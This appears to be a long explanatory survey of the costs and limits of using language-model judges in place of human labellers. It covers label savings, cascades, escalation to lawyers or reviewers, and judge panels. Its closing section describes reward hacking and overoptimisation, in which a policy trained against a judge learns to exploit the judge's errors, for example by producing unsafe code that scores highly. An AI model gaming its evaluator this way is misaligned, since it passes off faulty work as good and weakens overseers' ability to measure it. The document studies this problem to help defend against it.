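For a calibrated judge, the mean squared error is half the average probability it assigns to the wrong verdict. If that average is at least the model's own error rate, 1 − b, the mean squared error is at least (1 − b)/2, and

ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b)

Since b can't exceed 1, ρ² can't exceed one half. A very good model makes few mistakes, and a judge that makes just as many can't reliably identify the model's mistakes. In the extreme case above, where the model is right wherever the judge is right, ρ² is at most 1/9 and the developer saves at most 11% of the labels.

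Actual savings were usually smaller than the limit allows. Dorner and colleagues tested judges from 2024 on MT-Bench and on two sets of factual questions, MMLU and TruthfulQA. With yes-or-no verdicts, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Using the judge's probabilities increased the saving, which slightly exceeded a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, a model 5% less accurate. Those models are now old, but the same limit applies to a newer judge whenever the model it evaluates is at least as good as the judge.

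The maximum saving is larger when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many, the maximum saving is a factor of 2/ε, so a judge with half the model's error rate could reduce 1,000 labels to 250 at best. A company that deploys a small model to save money may have access to a better judge. A developer may also have plenty of data for training a specialised judge, or judging may be easier than doing the task. In the coding example, a judge that can run an attack on the database may be far better at finding unsafe functions than the assistant is at avoiding them.

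Dividing the cases into groups could help too, because a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger on some subjects. This rarely happened on MMLU. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the saving stayed below a factor of two in all 57 subjects. Even when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, the saving exceeded a factor of two in only six subjects.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's rates of true and false acceptance in its estimate, and can let them vary between kinds of output. If a developer already knew these rates from earlier work, the factor-of-two limit would not apply, because the proof assumes that the labels are the only source of information about the judge. But rates measured on one model may not hold for a better one, whose remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot.

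The theorem is about measuring an overall score. A judge that saves few human labels when measuring the assistant's accuracy can still stop many unsafe functions from reaching users.

### When judge calls cost money

Choi and colleagues add the price of the judge to the comparison. In their method, people check some of the model's answers, which shows how often the judge accepts right answers (s) and wrong ones (α). The judge then accepts a share q of a much larger set, and the estimate of the model's accuracy θ is

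θ = (q − α) / (s − α)

If s and α are close together, small errors in any of the three rates become large errors in θ. Choi and colleagues show that using the judge costs less than having people check a random sample to the same precision when

(√A + √(D × c / c_H))² < θ(1 − θ)

where c is the price of one judge verdict, c_H is the price of one human label, and

A = [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]² / (s − α)²

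D = q(1 − q) / (s − α)²

A represents the uncertainty from having few human labels, and D represents the uncertainty from having few judge verdicts. The required precision cancels out, so it affects both costs equally.

If an assistant is right 80% of the time, and a judge accepts 95% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, a developer with free verdicts needs 719 human labels to match 1,000 direct human checks. If a verdict costs 1% as much as a human label, the total saving falls from 28% to about 4%. If the judge instead accepts half of the wrong answers, it is still correct in 86% of cases, but the developer needs more than 2,300 labels to match the same 1,000 checks.

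Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Only 6 of the 56 pairings would have saved human labels. In the best one, GPT-5.5 judged the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and using the judge saved money if a human label cost more than about $0.09, at October 2026 prices. For the other five pairings, the break-even price of a label ranged from $0.34 to $21.55. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but using it would have required four times as many labels as checking answers directly. On 1,000 questions that included images, no pairing saved labels.

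These results say as much about the estimate as about the judges. The method doesn't use the optimal weighting that Dorner and colleagues describe, so a poor judge can make it worse than having no judge. For the invented judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers, ρ is 0.75, and optimal weighting would need only 438 labels instead of 719. For the one that accepts half of them, it would need 731 instead of more than 2,300. Putting prices into Dorner and colleagues' variance formula gives a simpler condition:

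(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√(c / c_H))² < 1

At ρ = 0.6, the judge lowers the total cost if a verdict costs less than a ninth as much as a human label. This still assumes the developer knows the best weight. Choi and colleagues' version is also optimistic, because it leaves out the cost of finding enough wrong answers to measure α. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, people have to check about 2,000 answers to find 100 wrong ones.

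A developer can also save some labels without a judge. Choi and colleagues asked each model how confident it was in its answers, grouped the answers by confidence and took a random sample from each group in proportion to its size. The models' confidence was badly calibrated, but that doesn't bias the estimate, because confidence only determines the groups. With 200 labels, the typical error in GPT-5.5's estimated accuracy was 2.46 points. It would be about 2.8 points with an ordinary random sample of 200, so the grouping saved roughly a fifth of the labels.

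### Sending the hard cases to people

When the labels are for training, nobody needs an unbiased estimate, so people can concentrate on cases where the automatic label is probably wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this for preference data in a method called reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback:

1. A general model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, chooses the better answer in every pair.
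2. A reward model trains on those choices. The researchers then rank the pairs by how much higher it scores the chosen answer than the rejected one. A large gap suggests an easy case that GPT-4o probably got right, whereas a small or negative gap suggests a hard case or a mistake.
3. Where the reward model disagrees most strongly with GPT-4o's choice, the method reverses the label without asking anyone. People label the next most doubtful cases.
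4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more influence, and on the automatic labels that look reliable. The process then starts again from the ranking.

The researchers ran this on a random quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations, accuracy on held-out human preferences rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6%, with human labels for 6% of the full dataset. On TL;DR, a set of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, with human labels for 7%. Compared with randomly chosen labels, the gain per human label was 15.9 times as large on the conversations and 5.3 times as large on the summaries. Without any new human labels, five rounds of the procedure raised accuracy on the conversations only from 75.0% to 75.7%.

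Xu and colleagues then trained a policy on each set of labels with DPO, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each policy's answers with those the model gave before DPO.

| Labels used to train the policy | Win rate, conversations | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
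| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The targeted labels beat the complete human set, although they came from the same human annotations. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their method's removal of noisy labels. They did not clean the fully human data this way, so the comparison doesn't show that people add nothing beyond the first 6%. On summaries, GPT-4o's labels alone came within a point of the human ones, which left little room for any human labels to improve the result. A language model chose the winners, so the win rates may partly reflect preferences it shares with GPT-4o.

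The 6% is also measured in labels rather than hours. The cases that are hard for GPT-4o probably take people longer to label too, so the saving in working time is likely to be smaller.

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues choose which pairs people should label by the expected effect on the finished judge, here a reward model, rather than by doubt about individual labels. They collected both human and model labels for 10,000 pairs, then trained a predictor to estimate how well a reward model would perform with a given mixture of the two. A router uses these predictions to select the pairs sent to people. The selected mixtures produced better reward models than human or model labels alone. Prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns were among those that benefited from human labels. Building the router requires a dataset with both kinds of label, so it reduces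 human labeling only on later datasets.

### Refreshing expert feedback

A policy can learn to exploit a judge trained on a fixed dataset, however efficiently that dataset was labelled. For this reason, people kept labelling throughout training in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) ask how little expert time such a process needs. They train a policy against a cheap judge, collect detailed written feedback from an expert on the policy's latest outputs, update the judge and continue training. In the version that updates the judge's prompt, they pause to collect new feedback when the expert's scores begin to fall, a sign of overoptimisation.

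The expert was a stronger language model standing in for a person. Claude Opus 4.1 assessed short stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed plans for AI safety experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. In both cases the judge started as a copy of the policy. Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 assessments at most. They counted the resulting improvement as 100% and measured what share of it each method that used fewer expert assessments achieved.

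| How the judge uses expert feedback | Qwen3-8B, stories | Claude Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated through its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert assessments | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on the feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

Updating the prompt took few resources but did not beat the unmodified judge for Haiku. The unmodified-judge baseline also needed experts to check when to stop training. Fine-tuning worked much better, particularly when the judge learned from the expert's whole written assessment. A judge trained only on the scores was easier to exploit, which fits the evidence from HelpSteer3 that written reasons contain information that verdicts lack.

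Most of the expert assessments in the prompt-based version were used for measurement. For the stories, each new rubric drew on ten examples, but choosing among 20 candidate prompts took 800 assessments, and every check for overoptimisation took another 100. A developer who budgets only for the feedback that teaches the judge would greatly underestimate the number of assessments needed.

Ye and Benton also tried favouring prompt examples where the judge was inconsistent or disagreed with the expert. This worked no better than choosing at random, whereas targeting made a large difference for Xu and colleagues, perhaps because the two methods use labels differently. In RLTHF, a targeted label replaces a probable mistake in the training data. In a prompt, five or ten examples have to convey general standards, and unusual cases may be no better at that than ordinary ones.

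A tenfold reduction in human labels could still leave experts with a lot of work. If the full run needs 100,000 assessments, they would have to make 10,000, which would take more than 3,300 hours at 20 minutes per research plan. Human experts may also be less consistent than a single model, or give feedback that is harder for a judge to learn from.

### What one human label is worth

All these calculations treat the human label as correct, but people often disagree. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes work by researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology on how many people should rate each case. They built a simulator of human ratings from five real datasets on toxic comments, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures. They tested thousands of ways to split a budget between the number of cases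 and the number of raters per case, and checked whether each split could reliably identify the better of two models.

About 1,000 ratings were often enough if the researchers divided them well, for example into 333 cases with three raters each or 100 cases with ten. To capture the range of opinion, they generally needed more than ten raters per case, compared with the usual three to five. Many cases with a few raters each worked better for measuring how often a model matches the majority view. Using more than ten raters therefore helps mainly when the developer wants to measure disagreement, as may be the case for offensiveness. It matters less when raters are checking whether a function has a security hole, because a rater who demonstrates an attack has shown that the hole exists, however many others missed it.

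A judge is more valuable when each trusted label combines ratings from several people. A label that requires ten ratings costs about ten times as much as one that requires a single rating, so paying for judge calls is easier to justify. A judge also can't predict one person's quirks, so it can replace fewer labels when each comes from a single rater. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the average of many raters, and a single rater's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with that average. If their errors are independent, the judge's correlation with the single rater is only 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the maximum saving in labels falls from 64% to 31%.

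Showing raters the judge's verdict can make their labels unreliable as a check on the judge, even if it speeds up labeling. In the earlier example, the judge was 8 points too generous. If raters who see its verdicts adopt them in half the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, the measured difference shrinks to 4 points, and the corrected estimate is 86% instead of 82%. The correlation between judge and rater also rises, which makes this less accurate estimate look more precise.

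AI assistance doesn't necessarily save time either. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, labellers who worked with critiques were slightly slower than those without them. Raters may follow a bare verdict more readily than a critique, because a verdict gives them nothing specific to check. But OpenAI's reviewers read the critique alongside the answer when they marked down answers first rated "flawless", so persuasion may have played some part there too.

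A developer can avoid much of this problem by collecting the labels used to measure the judge before anyone sees its verdicts. Reviewers looking for faults in flagged answers can still see the critiques, as long as their labels don't count as independent evidence that the judge was right.

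## What does judging cost to run, and what do cascades save?

Developers pay for most human labels once but pay for a judge every time it runs. Using a stronger model, letting it reason for longer or averaging several verdicts can make the judge more accurate, but each raises the cost per case. A cascade limits this cost by running a cheap judge first and using an expensive one only where the cheap judge seems likely to be wrong.

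### The price of extra accuracy

Lail and Markham, who work for the evaluation vendor Composo AI, priced several ways of improving a judge without training it. They used 1,753 cases from RewardBench 2. In each case, the judge scores four answers from 1 to 10 in separate calls. Its verdict is right only if the best answer scores higher than the other three, so a tie for the top score counts as a mistake. In the table, 1.0 is the cost of scoring each of the four answers once with GPT-5.4.

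| Judge | Scores per answer | Added criterion | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | No | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | Yes | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | No | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | Yes | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | No | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | Yes | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | No | 71.4% | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | No | 84.8% | 1.3 |
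| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | Yes | 85.8% | 1.3 |

Small models gained the most from repeated scoring. Eight scores from the smallest model, GPT-5.4 nano, were about as accurate as one from GPT-5.4, at 40% of the price. GPT-5.4 mini with an added criterion matched eight plain scores from GPT-5.4 at about a quarter of the price. Claude Haiku 4.5, another small model, had the highest accuracy. The first three scores provide about 70% of the gain, so a developer doesn't need all eight. Eight scores cost only five times as much as one because the estimate counts the price of the input only once. The total would be higher with a provider that charges for the input every time.

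Some of the gain from repeated scoring comes from breaking ties. GPT-5.4 produced ties in 20.4% of cases when it scored each answer once and in 4.5% when it scored each answer eight times. The share of cases where it chose a wrong answer outright, calculated by subtracting ties from all mistakes, rose from 7.9% to 14.0%. A developer who can pass ties to a person or a better judge may gain less from the extra scores than the table suggests.

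The added criterion is a single sentence suited to the type of case. For mathematics, it is an instruction to check that the reasoning is valid and the final answer accurate. It costs almost nothing, but it can reduce accuracy. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave eight scores per answer, the criterion lowered its accuracy on mathematics from 89.0% to 75.3%. RewardBench 2 labels each case with its type, but a live application would need a way to identify the type.

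Lail and Markham turned off the models' reasoning throughout, so their results don't show whether eight quick scores are better value than one careful judgement.

### When written reasoning is worth its price

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models judging with and without writing out their reasoning first, on three judging benchmarks. It uses open Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which can judge either way.

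Reasoning gave the largest gains for its cost in mathematics and coding. It helped little on questions about safety and general knowledge, and sometimes lowered accuracy. Zhang and colleagues concluded from individual cases that reasoning helps when the judge has to verify something, such as the steps of a calculation. It adds little when the better answer is obvious, and it can do harm when the judge starts to consider irrelevant points. The benefit was smaller in the larger models, which already judged better without reasoning.

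The safety result probably doesn't carry over to security holes in code. Safety questions in RewardBench 2 are about refusing harmful requests. Judging the database function instead requires tracing the customer's name from the user to the query, which is much closer to the checking that reasoning helps with.

A developer can decide whether reasoning is worth paying for by dividing its extra price by the gain in accuracy. If reasoning adds one cent per case and raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, each additional correct verdict costs 10 cents. If it raises accuracy by one point, each costs $1.

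Zhang and colleagues also built a router, RACER, that decides for each case whether to turn on reasoning. It aims for the highest accuracy within an average token budget. An ordinary router learns from a fixed set of past cases, so it may overspend or choose badly when users start sending different ones. RACER prepares for this by giving more weight in training to the cases that go badly:

weight for accuracy ∝ exp((average reward − reward) / τ)

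weight for the budget ∝ exp((cost − average cost) / τ)

The reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a right one when τ = 1, and about 7.4 times as much when τ = 0.5. Expensive cases also count more towards the budget. Zhang and colleagues report that RACER is more accurate for its cost than other routers when the test cases differ from the training cases. A router trained this cautiously may leave some of its budget unspent when the test cases are like the training cases.

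### How a cascade works

RACER chooses between two modes before either has produced a verdict. A cascade runs the cheap judge first and uses the result to decide whether to pay for more:

1. The cheap judge gives a verdict and an estimate of its confidence.
2. The system compares the confidence with a threshold.
3. If the confidence is high enough, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the case goes to a more expensive judge.
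4. The second judge can have a threshold too, and pass the cases it is unsure of to a person.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9. The cheap judge approves a standard version of the database function with 0.96 confidence, so the system accepts the verdict. The assistant then writes a version that builds the query in an unusual way. The cheap judge approves it with only 0.62 confidence, so the system sends it to the expensive judge.

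If the cheap judge costs c₁ per case, the expensive one costs c₂, and the system escalates a share e of cases, the average cost is c₁ + e × c₂. This is less than using the expensive judge for everything when

e < 1 − c₁/c₂

If a cheap judge costs $0.01 per case and an expensive one costs $0.20, the cascade saves money as long as it escalates fewer than 95% of cases. If the cheap judge costs half as much as the expensive one, the cascade has to escalate fewer than half of cases to save money.

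A cascade can correct the cheap judge's mistakes only when that judge reports low confidence. If the cheap judge approves the unsafe function with a confidence of 0.97 because the code is tidy, the case never reaches the second judge. The second judge also has to be right where the first was wrong, which is less likely when their errors are correlated.

A good cascade therefore needs a confidence estimate that tends to be lower for wrong verdicts. Lail and Markham measured confidence by how much repeated scores varied. GPT-5.4 mini scored each answer eight times, and the system used GPT-5.4 for answers whose scores varied a lot. Variation only weakly predicted errors. Given one wrong verdict and one right one, the wrong one had the higher variation about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

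In one version, the variation determined how many GPT-5.4 scores to request for each answer. This reached 74.9% accuracy at a relative cost of 1.6, while using eight GPT-5.4 mini scores in every case reached 79.2% at a cost of 1.2. The 74.9% figure comes from only about 343 cases and has a margin of error of nearly five points, but the cascade still showed no advantage that would justify its higher cost.

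The way Lail and Markham escalated may also have contributed to the failure. Another version replaced the scores of individual answers, so GPT-5.4 might score two of the four answers in a case and GPT-5.4 mini the other two. They found that replacing individual scores rarely changed which answer won. Escalating the whole case would at least have put all four answers on the same scale.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

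A developer can set the threshold by trial and error, but some cascades come with a statistical guarantee. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) cites as an example *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025), whose cascade escalates cases according to the judge's confidence and guarantees a target rate of agreement with people.

Such a guarantee generally comes from testing thresholds on cases that people have already labelled. Suppose the developer wants at least 85% agreement with people. At a strict threshold, the cheap judge decides 300 of the labelled cases and agrees with people on 276 of them, or 92%. The true rate could be lower because the 300 cases are a sample, but a standard 95% confidence bound puts it at about 89% or higher, so this threshold passes. The developer then tries looser thresholds one at a time, stops when the bound falls below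 85%, and uses the last threshold that passed.

How much a cascade saves depends on how many cases clear the threshold, not on the guarantee. If the cheap judge can decide 60% of cases, the system makes 60% fewer calls to the expensive judge. If it can decide only 10%, the cascade may not be worth running.

This kind of guarantee covers average agreement over the cases the judge decides, provided new cases resemble the labelled ones. An 85% target allows disagreement on 15% of those cases, which could include most of the security holes if holes are rare.

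### From a reward model to a strong judge

Instead of repeated scores, *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain* measures how unfamiliar a case is. The cheap judge is a reward model with 8 billion parameters that compares two answers at once. The expensive judge is DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from 2025. The reward model calculates

uncertainty = √(1 + λ × distance)

where the distance is larger when the pair of answers is less like the training data, and λ sets how much that matters. A pair that the training data covers very well has an uncertainty close to 1. The system sends a pair to DeepSeek-R1 when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, such as 1.35.

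This measure is designed to exclude doubt that arises because the reward model rates two answers about equally. People may disagree about such pairs, and a stronger judge can't settle a difference of taste. A judge with broader knowledge is more likely to help when the pair is unlike anything in the training data.

The researchers compared sending the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks. RM-Bench is harder because its pairs include differences in style meant to mislead the judge.

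| Share of pairs sent (RewardBench; RM-Bench) | RewardBench, uncertain pairs | RewardBench, random pairs | RM-Bench, uncertain pairs | RM-Bench, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 9.2%; 10.7% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 24.1%; 26.7% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 42.5%; 44.1% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

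On RewardBench, 274 calls chosen by uncertainty gave about the same accuracy as 1,270 random ones, a saving of 78%. The system's running time fell by only 55%, from 541 seconds with the random calls to 245 with the chosen ones, because DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs. The saving in money is also smaller than the saving in calls when a judge writes more on hard cases, because those calls cost more.

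A developer is unlikely to call an expensive judge at random, so the more useful comparison is with calling it every time. None of the thresholds tested matched the overall accuracy of doing that. On RewardBench, the cascade avoided 57.5% of the calls and lost 0.7 points of accuracy. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark where the reward model made more mistakes, it avoided 55.9% and lost 6.2 points.

The researchers also used the cascade as the reward for training a chat model. The trained model's win rate on the Arena-Hard test was 29.8% when the cascade sent 18.3% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, 28.5% when a similar number were chosen at random to send, and 28.1% with the reward model alone. The researchers didn't train a model with DeepSeek-R1 judging every comparison, so we can't tell how much of the benefit of doing that the cascade kept.

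Calling the strong judge for every comparison would be slow. In the benchmark tests, the hosted strong judge could process 200 requests a minute. At that rate, the 18.3% of comparisons sent to it, or 21,363 calls, would take just under two hours, while judging every comparison would take nearly ten.

### When to stop adding judges

A cascade usually moves through its judges in a fixed order. Zhu and colleagues instead decide which judges belong in a panel at all, using a small set of labelled cases. For each candidate judge, they measure

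gain = error of the current panel − error of the panel with the new judge

The error here is the average squared difference between the panel's predicted score and the label. The most useful remaining judge is added to the panel each time, until none would improve it by more than a chosen amount, usually 0.005.

Suppose a panel has an error of 0.200. Adding a security judge lowers it to 0.190, so the system keeps that judge. Running an existing judge with a second prompt then lowers the error by only another 0.002, to 0.188, so the system leaves that prompt out. The system can also use a judge for just one type of case. If the security judge helps only with code that uses a database, the system can call it for that code alone, provided it can identify such code first.

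The table compares this method with calling every judge. A call to a language model costs 1, and a call to a program that checks answers costs 0.1. The last column gives the lowest error among the stacking methods, which fit a small model to combine all the judges' verdicts.

| Test | Cost, selected judges | Cost, all judges | Error, selected judges | Error, all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (LLMBar, Qwen3 version) | 3.28 | 7.00 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
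| Safety (JailbreakBench) | 2.29 | 7.00 | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 1.00 | 7.00 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Reasoning in school mathematics | 2.90 | 6.10 | 0.214 | 0.196 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 1.70 | 5.00 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| General preferences (RewardBench) | 1.80 | 7.00 | 0.029 | 0.020 |

On LLMBar, the selected judges matched the full panel with 53% fewer calls. For summaries, one judge did almost as well as seven. On RewardBench, however, the 74% saving came with about 45% higher error. The extra judges provided useful information there, though each added too little to pass the threshold.

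Squared error and the share of right verdicts can also rank panels differently. On the school mathematics test, the selected judges were right in 68.4% of cases, compared with 66.7% for a simpler panel that used every judge, but their squared error was slightly higher. A developer who only needs to accept or block an answer may care more about the share of right verdicts, whereas one who uses the score to decide which cases to escalate needs good probabilities.

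Zhu and colleagues added four exact copies of one judge to the pool to test whether the method wastes money on redundant judges. The method selected the same panel as before. Another method, which weighted judges by estimated reliability, used all eleven, and its error on LLMBar rose from 0.206 to 0.286 because the copied judge had too much influence.

The savings begin only after the developer has collected labels and run every candidate judge on the labelled cases. The judges chosen for each type of case also varied with how the data was divided, and even the assignments that Zhu and colleagues present as typical appeared in only five or six of ten random divisions. A developer with few labels may therefore end up with a different panel by chance.

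### Replacing a large judge with small ones

When a judge repeats the same narrow tasks many thousands of times, training small models to replace it can save more than calling it less often. In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to check factual claims by breaking them into questions. During training, a judge assessed each question and answer on criteria such as whether the source document could answer the question and whether the question covered only one point.

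Roy Dipta and colleagues first used Qwen3-32B, a general model with 32 billion parameters, as the judge. Training a model with it took 120 hours on two Nvidia H100 graphics processors, one for the model and one for the judge, or 240 GPU-hours. They then replaced the judge with eight small classifiers, one for each judging task, built on a shared model with about 400 million parameters. Training the model then took 48 hours on a single processor, 80% fewer GPU-hours than before. Including the 24 GPU-hours needed to train the classifiers, the total was 72, a reduction of 70%.

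The finished fact-checker was slightly less accurate. Its average fell from 86.3% to 85.8% on nine tests whose sources overlapped with the training data. On two unfamiliar tests, it fell from 62.5% to 61.0% and from 77.0% to 76.4%. The comparison appears to rest on one training run with each judge, so differences this small could be due to chance.

The 24 hours also leave out the GPU time used to produce the classifiers' training data, which consisted of verdicts Qwen3-32B had given in earlier runs, with between about 1,200 and 250,000 examples per task. A developer starting from nothing would first have to produce those verdicts. If that required one full run with the large judge, a project with two runs would need 240 + 24 + 48 = 312 GPU-hours, compared with 480 with the large judge both times. A project with ten runs would need 696 GPU-hours instead of 2,400.

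Because the small judges imitate a model rather than people, they can also learn its mistakes. Human labels could replace or correct some of the model's verdicts, but collecting them would add a cost beyond the 24 GPU-hours.

### Leaving the hardest cases to people

Many cascades end with a person, whose time usually costs far more than any automated judge. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a system for lawsuits in which one side has to hand over documents to the other. Lawyers must first remove privileged documents, such as confidential advice to a client. If they hand one over by mistake, the client may lose the right to keep it secret.

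The researchers created 5,000 artificial documents and had two lawyers label them. An agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, classified each document ten times. If the agent's labels varied too much, the system sent the document to a lawyer. The researchers tried three thresholds for this variation.

| Escalation | Documents sent to lawyers | Privileged documents wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.3% |
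| High threshold | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Middle threshold | 23.7% | 3.2% |
| Low threshold | 47.9% | 1.7% |
| Lawyers review everything | 100% | 0.4% |

At the middle threshold, lawyers reviewed 23.7% of the documents, and the share of privileged documents wrongly cleared was 61% lower than with no escalation. Sinha and colleagues estimate that this saves 76% of lawyers' time. The system still wrongly cleared 32 of every 1,000 privileged documents, while lawyers reviewing everything wrongly cleared 4. That is eight times the risk of full manual review, although Sinha and colleagues describe the two risks as "comparable".

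The time saved is probably also less than 76%, since the escalated documents are likely to be harder. The documents in the simulation were artificial, so the results are at best a rough guide to real cases. Even at the low threshold, which sent nearly half the documents to lawyers, mistakes got through because the agent gave some privileged documents consistent but wrong labels.

### A full account for 10,000 cases

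A developer can weigh a cascade's running costs against these missed faults. In an invented example, a cascade judges 10,000 answers from the coding assistant. A cheap judge reads all of them at $0.01 each and passes 20% to a stronger judge at $0.20 each. People review 2% of the original answers at $5 each.

| Stage | Cases | Price per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge | 10,000 | $0.01 | $100 |
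| Stronger judge | 2,000 | $0.20 | $400 |
| People | 200 | $5.00 | $1,000 |
| Whole cascade | 10,000 | $0.15 on average | $1,500 |
| People review everything | 10,000 | $5.00 | $50,000 |

The cascade saves $48,500, or 97%. If it misses ten more faults than people would have missed by reviewing every answer, the saving disappears once those extra faults cost an average of $4,850 each. If it misses 100 more, the break-even point falls to $485.

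Human review accounts for two-thirds of the cascade's running cost, even though people review only 2% of the answers. Halving the price of the cheap judge would save $50, while halving the number of human reviews would save $500. If people had to review 23.7% of cases, as in the legal simulation, the cascade's total cost would rise to $12,350, or about $1.24 per case.

This account still leaves out the cost of the labels needed to set the thresholds. Having people label 500 cases at $5 each would cost $2,500, which is more than the whole running cost. The developer can spread that cost over later batches, but only while the assistant and its users' requests stay much the same.

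Finding out how many faults the cascade misses costs even more. If ten faults remain among the 9,800 answers that no person reviewed, a random check of 500 would miss all ten about 59% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, people would have to check about 2,540 answers. That would cost $12,700, more than eight times as much as running the cascade.

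## Does a cheap judge hold up when a model is trained against it?

The calculation for 10,000 cases assumed that the judge would miss about the same share of faults in every batch. That assumption fails when a developer uses the judge's verdicts to train the policy, because training makes highly rated answers more common whether or not they deserve their rating.

If 1% of the functions a coding assistant writes are unsafe in a way that makes the judge rate them above any safe version, this lowers the judge's accuracy on a random test set by about one percentage point. But if the assistant writes 100 versions of a function and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling, it will keep an unsafe one 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning also favors high-scoring answers, because it trains the assistant to write more of whatever scored well. This can lead the assistant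 to kinds of answer that it almost never wrote before training and that are therefore missing from any test set.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy exploits a judge's errors, and overoptimisation when the judge's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

### How the two scores part

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The experiment needed a great many labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each small judge and tracked the policy's scores from both that judge and the gold model.

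The small judge's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the original policy. α sets how fast the gold score rises at first and β how strongly the judge's errors pull it down, and both depend on the judge. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2 and returns to its starting value at d = 4. For best-of-n the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the gold score peaks at about the best of 150 answers, and losing the whole gain would take about 24 million. Reinforcement learning has no similar limit on how far the policy can move, because each update starts from the last one.

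Random error alone can't explain the fall in the gold score, so the judge must also make a different kind of error, such as consistently overrating a certain type of answer. If the judge's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher scores would still raise the gold score on average, but by less than it raised the judge's score. If the gold score and the noise had equal variances, the gold score would rise half as much.

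Larger judges and judges trained on more data reached higher peaks, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but it didn't exploit the judge more. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard, had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found no clear rule for the number of labels, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, so developers can't use their curves to predict how much training a given labelling budget will support.

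### What ensembles prevented

If judges overrate different answers, a policy trained against several at once should be less able to exploit their errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, with a similar gold model and ensembles of five small judges. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They compared three ways to combine the judges' scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the judges.

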